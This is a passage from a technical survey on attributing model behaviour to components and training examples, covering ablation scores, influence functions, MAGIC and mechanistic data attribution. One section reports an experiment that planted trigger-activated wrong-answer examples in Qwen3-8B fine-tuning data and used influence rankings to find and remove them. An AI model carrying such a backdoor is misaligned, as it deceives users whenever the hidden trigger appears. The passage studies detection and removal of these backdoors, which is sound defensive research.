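Kim and colleagues also varied the share of heads ablated from 12.5% to 87.5%. With shares above 50%, both tests needed fewer heads, and the results were similar across those shares. This fits the example network, where a and b score 0.25 each when 12.5% of units are off and 1.5 each when 75% are off. But high shares also suit a test that begins with every head ablated, so the result is not a reason to prefer them for a repair that switches off only a few heads.

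The scores depended more on what the photograph showed than on how the researchers worded the question. Across nine other wordings, the lists of scores had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.91, where 1 means two lists are proportional. Photographs of similar objects also produced similar scores, and the pattern held for sketches and clip art. A head's score had no clear relation to its attention weights on the image, although many studies use attention weights to choose heads.

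For LLaVA-1.5-7B, each photograph took about 0.81 hours on one graphics processor, or about 160 hours for all 200. Kim and colleagues tested only object naming and note that other tasks, such as reasoning or locating objects, might give different results.

### Reducing the number of runs

COAR fits a new linear model for every input, which accounts for much of the computation it needs. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) describes a method that fits one model for many inputs, though it scores parts of the input rather than components. The method randomly ablates each training example a few times and learns to predict the effects from the network's attention weights. It can then score new examples without further ablations.

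*Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) applies a similar idea to regions of an image, with 32 random ablations per training example. A linear model predicted the effects of ablation as accurately as deeper networks did. To score components this way, researchers would need a quick measurement of each component that predicts the effect of ablating it across inputs. Attention weights look unsuitable for heads, given what Kim and colleagues found, but gradient times activation is a plausible candidate.

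Answering a narrower question can take far fewer runs. Gong and colleagues needed 283 runs to check 141 candidate heads as backups for GPT-2 small's three main name-copying heads. Testing every pair of a candidate and a main head would take 567 runs and miss any interaction among three or more heads. Their approach works only when the investigator already knows which main components to remove.

### Adding interactions to the model

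One extra term would make the linear model of the example network exact. On Input 1, with each unit either on or off,

f = 2a + 2b − 2ab − 3c

The term −2ab cancels the second unit's contribution when both are on. But ResNet-50 has about 258 million pairs of filters, and 100,000 runs cannot determine a separate coefficient for each pair. Methods that include interactions therefore need some assumption about which pairs matter.

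*ProxySPEX* assumes that when several components interact strongly, smaller groups of those components usually have strong effects too. It fits boosted decision trees, a series of small trees that each correct the errors of the previous ones, and then extracts the largest interactions from the trees. The trees performed poorly in simulations where the assumption did not hold.

The researchers tested the method on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with multiple-choice questions about American history. They worked on three layers at a time, which gave 96 heads, and measured accuracy with each of 5,000 random sets of heads zeroed. This took about 1.7 seconds per set, or roughly two and a half hours on one graphics processor. They then used ProxySPEX and a linear fit to choose which heads to keep, based on the same runs. On new questions, the heads chosen by ProxySPEX gave higher accuracy for every number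 of heads and every group of layers they tried. There were only 111 new questions, so a single answer changed accuracy by 0.9 percentage points.

Interactions between heads in the same layer were stronger in later layers. Part of that interaction may come from the experiment, because the researchers scaled up the remaining heads' outputs to make up for the zeroed ones, so removing one head changed the output of every other head in its layer.

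Samy Mammeri and Christian Gagné replaced COAR's linear model with a Kolmogorov–Arnold network, a small network that learns a curve for each connection instead of a single weight. They approximated the fitted network with a formula and differentiated it with respect to several components to measure how those components interact. For units a and b in the formula above, this gives −2. In an abstract on the website of the AI institute Mila, they report that their method predicted the effects of ablations better than the linear model in preliminary tests on image classifiers, but they give no figures.

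*Higher Order Component Attribution via Learned Surrogates in High Energy Physics* (Laatu, Bal and colleagues, 2026) provides more detailed evidence. It studies transformers that classify jets, which are sprays of particles from a collision. The researchers made small random changes to the particles in each jet, not to the transformer's components, and also trained a Kolmogorov–Arnold network to predict how the output would change. With 50,000 changes per jet and at most 32 particles in each jet, they had far more data per input than COAR has per component.

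The fitted network's accuracy still depended on the transformer's architecture and depth. For an architecture that receives extra information about pairs of particles, it explained about 99% of the variance in the typical jet at every depth. For a transformer with ordinary attention, it explained almost all of the variance with one block, but only 85% to 88% with eight. So a more flexible model can also miss part of a deep network's response, even to small changes in a few inputs.

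## Estimating how training examples influenced a prediction

Component scores treat a network's weights as fixed, but a mistake may come from the training data, for example from mislabelled images of dogs. Measuring the influence of each of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images by retraining without it would take 50,000 training runs. Influence functions estimate the results of those runs from a single trained network.

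### Reweighting one training example

Let θ stand for all the network's parameters, such as its weights, and L(z, θ) for the loss on a training example z. Training on n examples minimises the average loss. Koh and Liang give one example a small extra weight ε, so that training minimises

average loss + ε × L(z, θ)

At the original minimum, the gradient of the average loss is zero. The new term adds εg, where g is the gradient of the loss on z. The parameters therefore move until the average loss has a gradient of −εg, which cancels the addition. A small move Δ changes the gradient of the average loss by HΔ, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of that loss. The Hessian measures how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Setting HΔ equal to −εg gives

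Δ = −ε × H⁻¹g

The effect on an output f is this move multiplied by the gradient of f with respect to the parameters:

change in f per unit of extra weight = −∇f · H⁻¹g

Removing z is the same as setting ε to −1/n, so it changes f by ∇f · H⁻¹g / n. A positive influence means that the example supports the correct class if f is the margin, but makes the prediction worse if f is the loss on a test photograph. Some papers score the effect of removal instead, which reverses the sign.

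Suppose a network has two parameters, and the gradient of its output is (2, −1). A training example has a loss gradient g = (0.5, 4), and the Hessian H is diagonal, with entries 1 and 4. Dividing each component of g by the matching diagonal entry of H gives H⁻¹g = (0.5, 1).

| | First parameter | Second parameter | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move per unit of extra weight | −0.5 | −1 | |
| Slope of the output | 2 | −1 | |
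| Effect on the output | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Effect if we ignore curvature | −1 | +4 | +3 |

The example moves both parameters, but the two effects cancel, so their total is 0. Ignoring curvature gives +3 because it overstates the second parameter's movement by a factor of four. When curvature is high, even a small change to a parameter raises the loss on the whole training set, so the other examples limit how far it moves.

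Koh and Liang show that leaving out the Hessian can be very misleading. They trained a logistic regression, a single-layer classifier, to tell handwritten 1s from 7s. Without H⁻¹, every training image of a 7 appeared to help with a test image of a 7, and every 1 appeared to hurt. This happened only because pixel values are never negative. With H⁻¹, many of the 7s had a harmful influence. On all ten digits, the full formula closely matched the effect of removing an image and retraining.

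A network with a million parameters has a Hessian H with a trillion entries, which is too large to invert. Koh and Liang instead approximate s = H⁻¹∇f by repeatedly multiplying H by a vector, which takes about as long as computing a gradient each time. They compute s once per prediction, and each training example's influence is then −s · g. In the two-parameter example, s is (2, −0.25), so the influence is −(1 − 1) = 0, as before.

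### Where neural networks break the conditions

The derivation assumes that training reached the minimum, that the loss is smooth and strictly convex (shaped like a bowl, with one lowest point), and that removing an example is a small change. Logistic regression with a penalty on large weights satisfies the first two conditions if trained for long enough. Neural networks usually satisfy neither, because their loss has many minima and training normally stops before reaching one. In some directions the curvature may be zero, so H has no inverse, or negative, so the formula gives a parameter change in the wrong direction.

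The usual remedy is to replace H with the Gauss–Newton matrix, which never has negative curvature if the loss is convex in the logits, and to apply damping, which adds a constant λ to the curvature in every direction. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) uses both.

Damping makes the influence estimate computable, but it also changes the estimate. With λ = 1, the curvatures in the two-parameter example become 2 and 5, and the predicted effect changes from 0 to −0.5 + 0.8 = +0.3. As damping increases, the ranking of examples gets closer to one that ignores curvature.

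### Accuracy in high dimensions

Influence functions can be inaccurate even when the loss is convex. Removing an example also removes its contribution to the Hessian, but the formula still uses the Hessian of the full training set. A single Newton step uses the Hessian of the remaining data, which makes it more accurate but requires inverting a new Hessian for each set of removed examples.

Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, take the Newton step for each example separately and add up the results. In logistic regression, this only requires a correction to the ordinary influence:

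rescaled influence = influence / (1 − h)

Here h is the example's leverage, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much of the curvature in the example's direction comes from the example itself. The correction barely changes the estimate when h is 0.01 but doubles it when h is 0.5. Average leverage is at most the number of features divided by the number of examples, so the correction matters most when there are many features relative to examples.

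Rubinstein and Hopkins tested both versions on five two-class tasks with images, sounds and emails, removing between 0.1% and 5% of the training data. The rescaled predictions were close to the true effects of retraining, while ordinary influence functions typically underestimated them. The difference disappeared under a strong penalty on large weights. When they added a mislabelled example of a car to the training set, the ordinary formula again underestimated the effect of removing it. Because the correction is largest for examples with high leverage, it can change how examples rank as well as the size of their estimated effects.

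Their later proofs, in *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions* (2026), give the size of the error for logistic regression on random, normally distributed features. With n examples, d features and k examples removed at random, and ignoring constants and logarithmic factors,

error of the Newton step ≈ kd / n²

gap between the Newton step and the influence function ≈ (k^1.5 d^0.5 + k^0.5 d^1.5) / n²

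For one removed example, the influence function's error is therefore about √d times the Newton step's, or roughly ten times with 100 features. The proof covers only cases where d and k are much smaller than √n, although Rubinstein and Hopkins expect similar scaling beyond that. The results apply most directly to retraining only a network's last layer, since that is logistic regression on fixed features.

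### Approximating the Hessian

The simplest approximation, gradient similarity, leaves out the Hessian and takes the dot product of the two gradients, which gives +3 in the two-parameter example. A variant called TracIn adds up these products over several versions of the model saved during training.

TrackStar, the method in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024), first compresses each gradient to a much shorter list of numbers. It then estimates the curvature from how the entries of these compressed gradients vary together, which takes one pass over the data. The compression makes TrackStar practical for very large models, and the paper applies it to an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 365 million short passages.

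K-FAC keeps more of the Hessian's structure. For each layer, it approximates the curvature by combining two small matrices, one computed from the layer's inputs and the other from the gradients at its outputs. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its full curvature matrix would have a trillion entries, while the two small matrices have a million each.

### Differentiating through the training run

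Unrolling treats training as one long calculation and finds the derivative of the final output with respect to each example's weight, without needing the Hessian of the finished network. In the two-parameter example, suppose training resumes at the minimum with one extra unit of weight on the training example. Each step moves the parameters by 0.1 times the gradient, and we assume g and the curvature stay constant.

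The example pushes the parameters by −0.05 and −0.4 at every step. Each later step shrinks the earlier pushes to 90% of their size for the first parameter and 60% for the second, because the other examples pull the parameters back. After one step, the effect on the output is +0.3, which is gradient similarity times the step size. The effect rises to about +0.51 after five steps and falls to +0.34 after ten. With further training it approaches zero, as the total pushes approach −0.5 and −1, the changes that the influence function predicts. So the two methods describe the same training, gradient similarity after one step and the influence function after many.

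*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) computes this slope exactly for real training runs. The method starts from the gradient of the output at the final parameters and works back through every training step, adding up each example's contribution. To test the scores, Ilyas and Engstrom repeatedly removed a random 1% of the training data, retrained, and compared the predicted and actual losses across these runs. Shah and colleagues applied the same kind of test to component scores.

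For ResNet-9, a small image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, MAGIC's average rank correlation was 0.96, while existing methods reached 0.25. For Gemma-2B, a language model fine-tuned to follow instructions, it was 0.97, and existing methods did no better than chance. Removing more of the training data, up to 20%, made MAGIC's estimates less accurate because its linear approximation had to extrapolate further.

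These results hold for a single training run. Ilyas and Engstrom fixed the starting weights and the order of the data, so that only the removals could change the outcome. The training procedure also has to be smooth, meaning that a slight change in an example's weight changes the slopes only slightly. Many standard procedures are not smooth. A few hundred steps of preliminary training can be enough to fix this, but MAGIC then cannot measure the effect of data used in those steps.

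The other limit is computation, because estimating the influences on one prediction takes three to five times as long as training the model, or about 15 minutes on one graphics processor for the CIFAR-10 network. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) reduce the total time for many predictions in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*. One pass back through training can measure influence on any weighted sum of outputs, such as the loss on one photograph plus twice the loss on another. They measure influence on a few well-chosen sums and use the results to estimate the influences on each prediction.

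### The dispute over fragility

Researchers questioned the use of influence functions in neural networks before these methods appeared. In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) compared the estimates with the effects of removing training examples and continuing to train. They used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. For the test image with the highest loss, the rank correlation was 0.87 for a network with 2,600 parameters and 0.22 for ResNet-50. For an image with a typical loss, the correlations were 0.82 and 0.19.

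Results also depended on weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small. Without it, the correlation for the small network fell from 0.87 to 0.35. But on CIFAR-10, several networks did better without weight decay.

On ImageNet, the correlations were below 0.15 for both photographs tested, but the retraining results were unreliable. When Basu and colleagues trained the network for two more passes over the complete dataset, the loss on one photograph fell by 0.679, enough to hide the effect of removing one of the 1.2 million training images.

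In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) traced most of the disagreement between influence functions and retraining to differences in what the two measure. Retraining from scratch can end at a different minimum. Damping keeps the parameters close to their current values, but retraining does not. If training stopped early, retraining also includes the effect of training for longer. Errors from the straight-line estimate and the approximate inverse were much smaller.

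"If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?" proposes comparing influence functions with the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). Computing the PBRF means adjusting the network to raise the loss on the removed example, while penalising changes to its parameters and to its predictions on the other training examples. The table gives rank correlations between influence estimates and each kind of measurement on MNIST.

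| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from the trained weights | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small fully connected network | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

Bae and colleagues removed only 20 examples per network, so the individual correlations are imprecise, but the PBRF comes first or close to first in every row. *Steering by Influence* (2026) and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explain influence functions this way. Still, this explanation answers the criticism by changing what influence functions are meant to estimate. The PBRF may be good enough for finding mislabelled examples, but someone who plans to delete data and retrain needs to know what retraining will do.

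Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, challenged the claim that influence estimates are worse for larger networks. They repeated one of the 2020 experiments 50 times, on a dataset of 150 iris flowers, and found no significant effect of a network's width or depth on the estimates' accuracy. They suspect that the retraining test is unreliable for larger networks, because sharp jumps in the loss suggested that these networks left their original minimum during retraining. But in their own tests on images, the estimates still became much less accurate as network size increased.

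MAGIC shows that a straight-line estimate can predict the results of retraining very well when the randomness of training is fixed and the slope is computed exactly, at least if few training examples are removed. The low correlations in earlier work therefore do not show that such prediction is impossible in neural networks.

### How the question changes the ranking

Even when influence is calculated exactly, different definitions of it can rank the same training examples differently. In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) define influence by three choices: which output to measure, how to change the training example, and how to train the model afterwards. They tested each choice on a logistic regression that classifies pictures of clothing, for which they could compute the effects accurately.

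Ranking training examples by their effect on the logit or the margin gave a very different order from ranking them by their effect on the loss, even with the same change and the same single training step. Removing an example gave a different ranking from increasing its weight, and the difference grew with the size of the increase. The ranking after five training steps was nearly the same as after one, but the ranking after training to the new minimum was almost unrelated to the one-step ranking. Similarly, the effect in the two-parameter example is +0.3 after one step and zero at the end of training.

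When Li and colleagues held all three choices fixed, the estimates still became less accurate as the change grew. Disagreement between two methods is therefore evidence of an error only if both estimate the same quantity.

The choice of output matters in practice. Li and colleagues gave wrong labels to 20% of a CIFAR-10 training set, then used 5,000 correctly labelled images to find the mislabelled examples. The table shows the share of mislabelled examples among the 10% ranked most harmful.

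| Method | Loss | Correct class's logit | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient similarity | 51% | 39% | 51% |
| TracIn | 54% | 83% | 70% |
| Influence function | 65% | 49% | 78% |

Random choice found 20%. The loss is the usual choice of output, but it was not clearly the best for any of the three methods. Switching to the logit improved TracIn but made the influence function worse. Removing the top 10% of training examples and retraining raised test accuracy by 3.2 percentage points when TracIn used the logit and by 1.1 points when it used the loss.

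In language models, the choice of which output to measure also determines which kind of bad training example the ranking finds. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on science questions, some with wrong answers and others with explanations that belonged to different questions. Measuring the answer's logit or margin worked far better for finding the wrong answers, while measuring the loss on the explanation worked better for finding the mismatched explanations.

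They also planted examples that taught the model to give a wrong answer when a trigger appeared in certain contexts. When they used TracIn with the answer's logit, 95% of the examples ranked in the top 5% were planted, compared with 57% when they used the loss on the whole response. After they removed the top-ranked 10% of examples and retrained the model, the trigger's success rate fell from 81% to about 5%, and accuracy on ordinary questions barely changed. This is strong evidence that the highly ranked examples caused the wrong answers. But using gradient similarity instead of TracIn with the same logit gave only 32%, so measuring influence on a suitable output does not guarantee a good ranking.

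### Retraining language models without selected data

Planted errors are easier to study than ordinary knowledge because researchers know which examples they planted. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) studied ordinary grammar and facts. They trained GPT-2-type models on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). For each property, such as a grammatical construction, they trained a second model on the same data without the sentences that had that property. They kept only the test questions that the first model answered correctly and the second got wrong.

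For each of these questions, they ranked training sentences by each sentence's influence on the correct answer minus its influence on a wrong one. This is like using the difference between two class logits to study a classifier's error. The table shows how many of the top ten sentences had the property under the best of three methods (gradient similarity, TrackStar and K-FAC) and under BM25, a standard search method that matches words.

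| Property | Share of the top ten with the property | BM25 |
|---|---|---|
| "There are few cars", not "There are all cars" | Up to 86% | Lower |
| Word order in questions with "which" | Up to 51% | About the same |
| Words such as "anymore" that need a negative | Up to 51% | Lower |
| "The boy hurt himself", not "herself" | 30% | 100% |
| Facts, model trained on mixed public text | 35% | Lower |
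| Facts, model trained on Wikipedia | 26% | Lower |

K-FAC gave the best results on all four grammatical properties and TrackStar gave the best results on facts, while gradient similarity was consistently the weakest. The comparison on facts puts BM25 at a disadvantage because subtracting the score for the wrong answer leaves only matches with the answer word. BM25 improved substantially when Sindlinger and colleagues ranked training examples by the score for the correct answer alone.

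Many of the remaining sentences were relevant. A sentence like "the boy hurt his knee" may help a model learn "the boy hurt himself". For facts in the Wikipedia model, 66% of the texts in K-FAC's top ten mentioned only one of the two things the fact connects, such as Paris without France, and 19% mentioned both. Part of this may be an artefact of scaling all gradients to the same length, which gives more weight to very short texts. About 22% of the top-ranked texts were fragments without a verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23."

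The test also gives weaker evidence for facts than for most of the grammar. Removing the relevant sentences lowered accuracy on facts by only 3.7 percentage points in the mixed-text model and 3.2 in the Wikipedia model. That left 52 facts that the mixed-text model learned only when those sentences were present, and 261 for the Wikipedia model. Sindlinger and colleagues trained with one random seed and searched about five million sentences instead of the full training set.

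The retraining experiment also removed all the sentences with a property together, so it shows that the group mattered, but not that the ten highest-ranked sentences did. Testing those ten would require removing only them and training again, and the effect might be too small to measure if thousands of similar sentences remained.

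## Finding which components a training example changed

An influence estimate gives each training example one number for the whole network. An investigator may learn from it that a mislabelled photograph of a dog lowered the margin on another photograph, but not whether it did so by changing a few filters or thousands. However, the number is a sum with one term for each parameter, so the investigator can add up the terms for each component separately.

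### Splitting the score

For an output f,

influence = Σ (slope of f with respect to a parameter) × (move of that parameter)

The moves are the entries of −H⁻¹g, and a component's share is the sum over its own weights. If each parameter in the earlier two-parameter example is a separate component, the shares are −1 and +1.

The total is zero, so ranking by it would make this example look irrelevant, even though reversing only the first component's change would raise the output by 1. The second component changed twice as much as the first, but its effect was no larger because the output is half as sensitive to it.

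### When the Hessian links components

The Hessian in that example is diagonal, so moving one parameter doesn't change the slope of the training loss with respect to the other. In a real network it usually does. Suppose both off-diagonal entries are 1 instead of 0. The influence can then be split by move, which credits each parameter with the effect of its own movement, or by gradient, which credits each parameter with the full effect of the example's gradient component for it, including the movement this causes in other parameters.

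| | First parameter | Second parameter | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not linked, either split | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Linked, split by move | +1.33 | +1.17 | +2.5 |
| Linked, split by gradient | −1.5 | +4 | +2.5 |

The example pushes both parameters down, but lowering the second raises the first, which ends 0.67 higher. Splitting the change by move shows which components hold it, and splitting it by gradient shows where the example caused it.

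K-FAC removes this ambiguity between matrices because it approximates the Hessian separately for each weight matrix and ignores the links between them. Both splits then give each matrix the same share. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* uses this property to write an example's influence as a sum over layers. However, ignoring the link in the table changes the total from 2.5 to 0. Links also remain inside each matrix, so a split by single neurons is still ambiguous.

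### Three different questions

Suppose the output is f = 2θ₁ − θ₂, the parameters are currently θ₁ = 3 and θ₂ = 0, and the Hessian's off-diagonal entries are zero.

| Question | Measure | θ₁ | θ₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| How far did the example move the component? | Move per unit of extra weight | −0.5 | −1 |
| How much did that move affect this prediction? | Slope × move | −1 | +1 |
| How much does the prediction depend on the component now? | Output minus output after zeroing | 6 | 0 |

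The example changed θ₂ most, but zeroing θ₂ has no effect. So a share of influence is a poor guide to which component to switch off, and a component score doesn't show which data produced the component. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) lists the mismatch between changes in parameters and changes in behaviour as one reason influence functions did poorly in its tests.

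Influence can also be calculated for examples the network never trained on. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, calculate it between a new input and a small set of trusted inputs, and flag the new input if the influence is weak. A high score means that the two inputs depend on the same parameters. It is evidence about the network's training history only if one of them was in the training data.

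### Layer-by-layer scores in language models

The layer sums in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* cover only the MLP weights and treat attention as fixed, so they cannot show that an example changed an attention head.

Vitel and Chhabra (2025), in *First is Not Really Better Than Last*, included attention layers and tested which layers give the most useful scores. They added wrong labels to eight language tasks, fine-tuned four models of up to 7 billion parameters, and ranked the training examples by their influence within one group of layers at a time. For each ranking, they removed the 30% of examples that looked most harmful and retrained with ten random seeds.

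In Mistral 7B, accuracy was 10% to 15% higher with the best group of layers than with the worst, which was usually the final classification layer. Early and middle attention layers generally worked best in the larger models, but later ones worked best in RoBERTa-Large, the smallest model. In Llama 3.2 1B, no group of layers did better than removing 30% of the examples at random.

Scores from early, middle and late layers correlated only weakly and could cancel when averaged, so Vitel and Chhabra tried voting instead. For each validation example that the model gets right, each layer gives k votes to the training example it ranks as most harmful, k − 1 to the next, and so on. Voting improved the results for two influence methods on Mistral and worsened them for a third. With TracIn, one of the two methods that improved, the classification layer rose from 12th place to joint first among all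 combinations of layer and method, so its scores had contained useful information that averaging obscured.

These experiments show where gradients best reveal a wrong label. The wrong labels may have done most of their damage in other layers.

### The examples that shaped one attention head

Mechanistic data attribution (MDA) works in the opposite direction, starting from a component and searching for the training examples that shaped it. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, replace the network's output with a score p for what the component does, and restrict the calculation to the component's own weights:

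influence on the component = −∇p · H⁻¹g

They applied it to two kinds of attention head. A previous-token head attends to the token just before the current one, and its score is its average attention to that token in random sequences. An induction head continues repeated patterns. If "A B" appeared earlier and A appears again, it raises the logit of B. Its score is the amount it directly adds to the logits of the correct next tokens in repeated random sequences.

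An attention head has four weight matrices. The query and key matrices together determine where the head attends, so Chen and colleagues treat them as one block and keep the links between them. For induction heads, they add separate influences for the value and output matrices, which determine what the head copies. Leaving out the value and output matrices made the selection of examples less effective.

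They trained four Pythia language models, with 14 to 160 million parameters, and scored every training sample from the period when the heads formed, between 0.7 and 1.2 million samples per model. Then they repeated that period either without the highest-scoring samples, at most 10% of the total, or with extra copies of them. Deleting these samples delayed or weakened the heads, and duplicating them sped up their formation. Doing either to random samples had little effect.

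This is good evidence that MDA finds data that affect a head's development, but the effect was mostly on timing. The altered models eventually reached similar scores, and an induction head still began to form when the researchers masked 95% of the samples at random.

Many of the top samples were highly repetitive, such as XML, LaTeX, code and strings like "AczgAczgAczg". Control samples matched for short repeated sequences, subject area and entropy had a weaker effect, so repetition was not the whole explanation. Chen and colleagues also had a language model extract patterns from the top 2,000 samples for the smallest model and write programs to generate similar text. Adding this text raised the induction head's score by 10% to 16% in the four models. In the largest model, the score rose from 0.508 to 0.558, but it reached 0.521 when the patterns came from that model's own top samples.

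The data selected for one head also affected others. Samples chosen for one induction head scored roughly ten times as high for other induction heads as for most other heads. In the 160-million-parameter model, the interventions strengthened some heads and weakened others, and one head's induction score fell by 0.26. MDA also leaves out indirect effects, such as when an example changes an earlier head that the induction head relies on.

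Scoring the samples took 11.6 GPU-hours for the smallest model and 384 for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2-7B. Chen and colleagues did not retrain any model above 160 million parameters, so they did not test whether the top samples affect the heads in larger models.

### Choosing data to change a component

Investigators who can estimate how each kind of data changes each component can also solve for the data that would produce a chosen change. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, estimate these effects without a Hessian. They randomly vary one component's weights, hold the others fixed, and record how the loss on a particular token varies with the average loss. They use this to calculate the token's susceptibility, an estimate of how weighting the token more heavily would shift a measure of the component.

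Suppose adding one unit of weight to pattern X raises the measure for component A by 2 and for component B by 1, while adding one unit to pattern Y raises only B's measure, by 1. The investigator can raise A's measure by 2 without changing B's by adding one unit of weight to X and removing one from Y. With many patterns and components, the investigator does the same calculation using the pseudoinverse of the table of susceptibilities, which gives the smallest suitable change to the data.

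Wang and Murfet used this approach in a 3-million-parameter language model to speed up, delay or prevent the formation of the induction circuit. They note that reweighting the available data cannot produce some changes to components.

### Influence on a concept

A behaviour such as giving malicious advice may not come from any single attention head. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) represent such a behaviour as a direction v in one layer's activations, which they find with a linear probe or a sparse autoencoder. They then calculate a training example's influence on the dot product of v and the activation, instead of on the output. Only weights up to that layer can affect this product, so all later layers have zero share of the influence.

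They also tested two scores that take less compute because they need no gradients. Projection Difference multiplies v by the activation on the training response minus the activation on the model's own response to the same prompt. Vector Filter multiplies v by the activation on the training response alone, so it measures whether a text expresses the concept rather than how much training on the text would change the model. A text that the model would have written anyway can score highly even though training on it would change the model little.

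Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B on four datasets. Half of each dataset was harmless, and the other half contained extreme opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code or mistakes in arithmetic problems. For each method, they removed the examples it ranked highest, retrained the model, and had a language model rate the new model's answers for "evil" on a scale from 0 to 100. Concept Influence did better than ordinary influence functions on every dataset. The scores that need less compute did well when the training data resembled the test questions, but Vector Filter sometimes failed completely on the arithmetic data.

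| Method | Time to score 1,000 examples |
|---|---|
| Vector Filter | 57 seconds |
| Projection Difference | 142 seconds |
| Ordinary influence function | 1,161 seconds |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 seconds |

The two slower methods also need an approximation of the Hessian, which these times leave out.

### Influence that changes during training

The same example can help a network at one stage of training and hinder it at another. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, measured this by making small random changes to the weights at many points in training. If the losses on two examples rise and fall together as the weights change, training on one should help with the other.

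Lee and colleagues first studied a small network learning the properties of eight living things. It learned to separate animals from plants, then mammals from birds, and then individual species. "Dog" helped the network learn "sparrow" while it was separating animals from plants, but hindered it while it was separating mammals from birds. Retraining without "dog" gave the same pattern. When they removed "dog" for only 100 passes through the data, the effect on "cat" was largest at about pass 6,000, where they had measured the peak influence.

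In one experiment on a 3-million-parameter language model, tokens in repeated patterns were given four times their normal weight for 500 training steps. Induction heads normally formed at about step 7,000. When the extra weight began at step 4,000 or 5,000, they formed earlier, in some cases by step 5,000. Beginning at step 2,000 made little difference, and beginning before that delayed the heads or prevented stable ones from forming. All runs used the same initial parameters and data order, so it is unclear how much the best time to add the weight would vary if these were different.

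Chen and colleagues found that high-influence samples from early, middle and late in the period all beat random samples when inserted into the same 100 steps. This is compatible with the result from Lee and colleagues, who changed when the network trained on the patterns, not where the samples came from.

TracIn sums a training example's effects on a prediction throughout training, so an example that first helped and later harmed the prediction can have a total close to zero.

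### Repair through the training data

To repair an error through data, an investigator removes, relabels or reweights influential examples and trains again. Relabelling replaces an example's gradient g with a new gradient g′, so for n training examples

change in f ≈ ∇f · H⁻¹(g − g′) / n

In the two-parameter example with no link, removing the training example has no predicted effect on f. If the corrected label gives a gradient of (−0.5, 0), relabelling raises f by 1/n. Removal and relabelling therefore need separate estimates. A correctly labelled example can also harm one prediction, so someone has to check the label before changing it.

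Examples, like components, should be chosen by considering both the target set and the reference set. Retraining can change every component, whereas a direct weight edit changes only the chosen weights. MDA can find the training examples that influenced a head, but Chen and colleagues did not use it to correct wrong predictions.

Kowal and colleagues tested a repair on real data. They fine-tuned Qwen2-7B to follow instructions, using the English part of OASST1, a collection of volunteer-written conversations. About 2% to 3% of the full collection is toxic. They then ranked the examples by estimated contribution to "evil", kept only the safest, and fine-tuned the original model again on those.

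| Model | Evil score (0 to 100) | Instruction-following score |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.5 | 38 |
| Fine-tuned on all the data | 2.3 | 67 |
| Fine-tuned on the safest 5%, chosen by Vector Filter | 0.8 | 67 |

The repair removed most of the added harmfulness without lowering the instruction-following score. But it discarded 95% of the data, although only a small share was toxic. Part of the improvement may also come from shorter training, because the evil score generally rose with the amount of data. Vector Filter gave the best result, even though it doesn't estimate the effect of training. Concept Influence did slightly worse than ordinary influence functions when Kowal and colleagues kept very little data, and better when they kept more than 10%.

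At the speeds in the earlier table, ranking 10,000 examples would take about ten minutes with Vector Filter and more than three hours with Concept Influence. Fine-tuning again on 5% of the data then takes less computation than the original fine-tuning. This repair took little computation because the harmful data was introduced in a short final stage of training. If a model learned the behaviour in pretraining, removing the data responsible could require repeating much of pretraining.

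## Testing whether a ranking of components is stable

Before changing the ten highest-scoring filters, an investigator should check whether different photographs or settings would produce the same ten. Researchers have tested this mostly on circuits in language models, which are lists of the connections or components that pass some cut-off. Those lists often change a great deal when the inputs or settings change.

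### Accuracy, stability and agreement

Scores are accurate if they match the measured effects of a specified ablation on specified inputs. Shah and colleagues tested accuracy on unseen random ablations. A ranking is stable if it stays much the same when the investigator draws new inputs of the same kind. Analysts agree if they reach the same ranking after making different but reasonable choices.

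A ranking can have one of these properties without the others. Patching a connection gives its exact effect on one sentence, but the ranking may be different for the next sentence. In the example network with b at 0.5, gradient times activation always scores unit a at 0. That score is stable but wrong, because zeroing a would lower f. If one analyst ablates unit c by zeroing it and another by replacing it with its average, each gets an accurate and repeatable score, but they disagree about whether c matters.

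### The bootstrap and the Jaccard index

Suppose an investigator scores three filters on five photographs and wants the two with the highest averages.

| Filter | Photo 1 | Photo 2 | Photo 3 | Photo 4 | Photo 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Q | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| R | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

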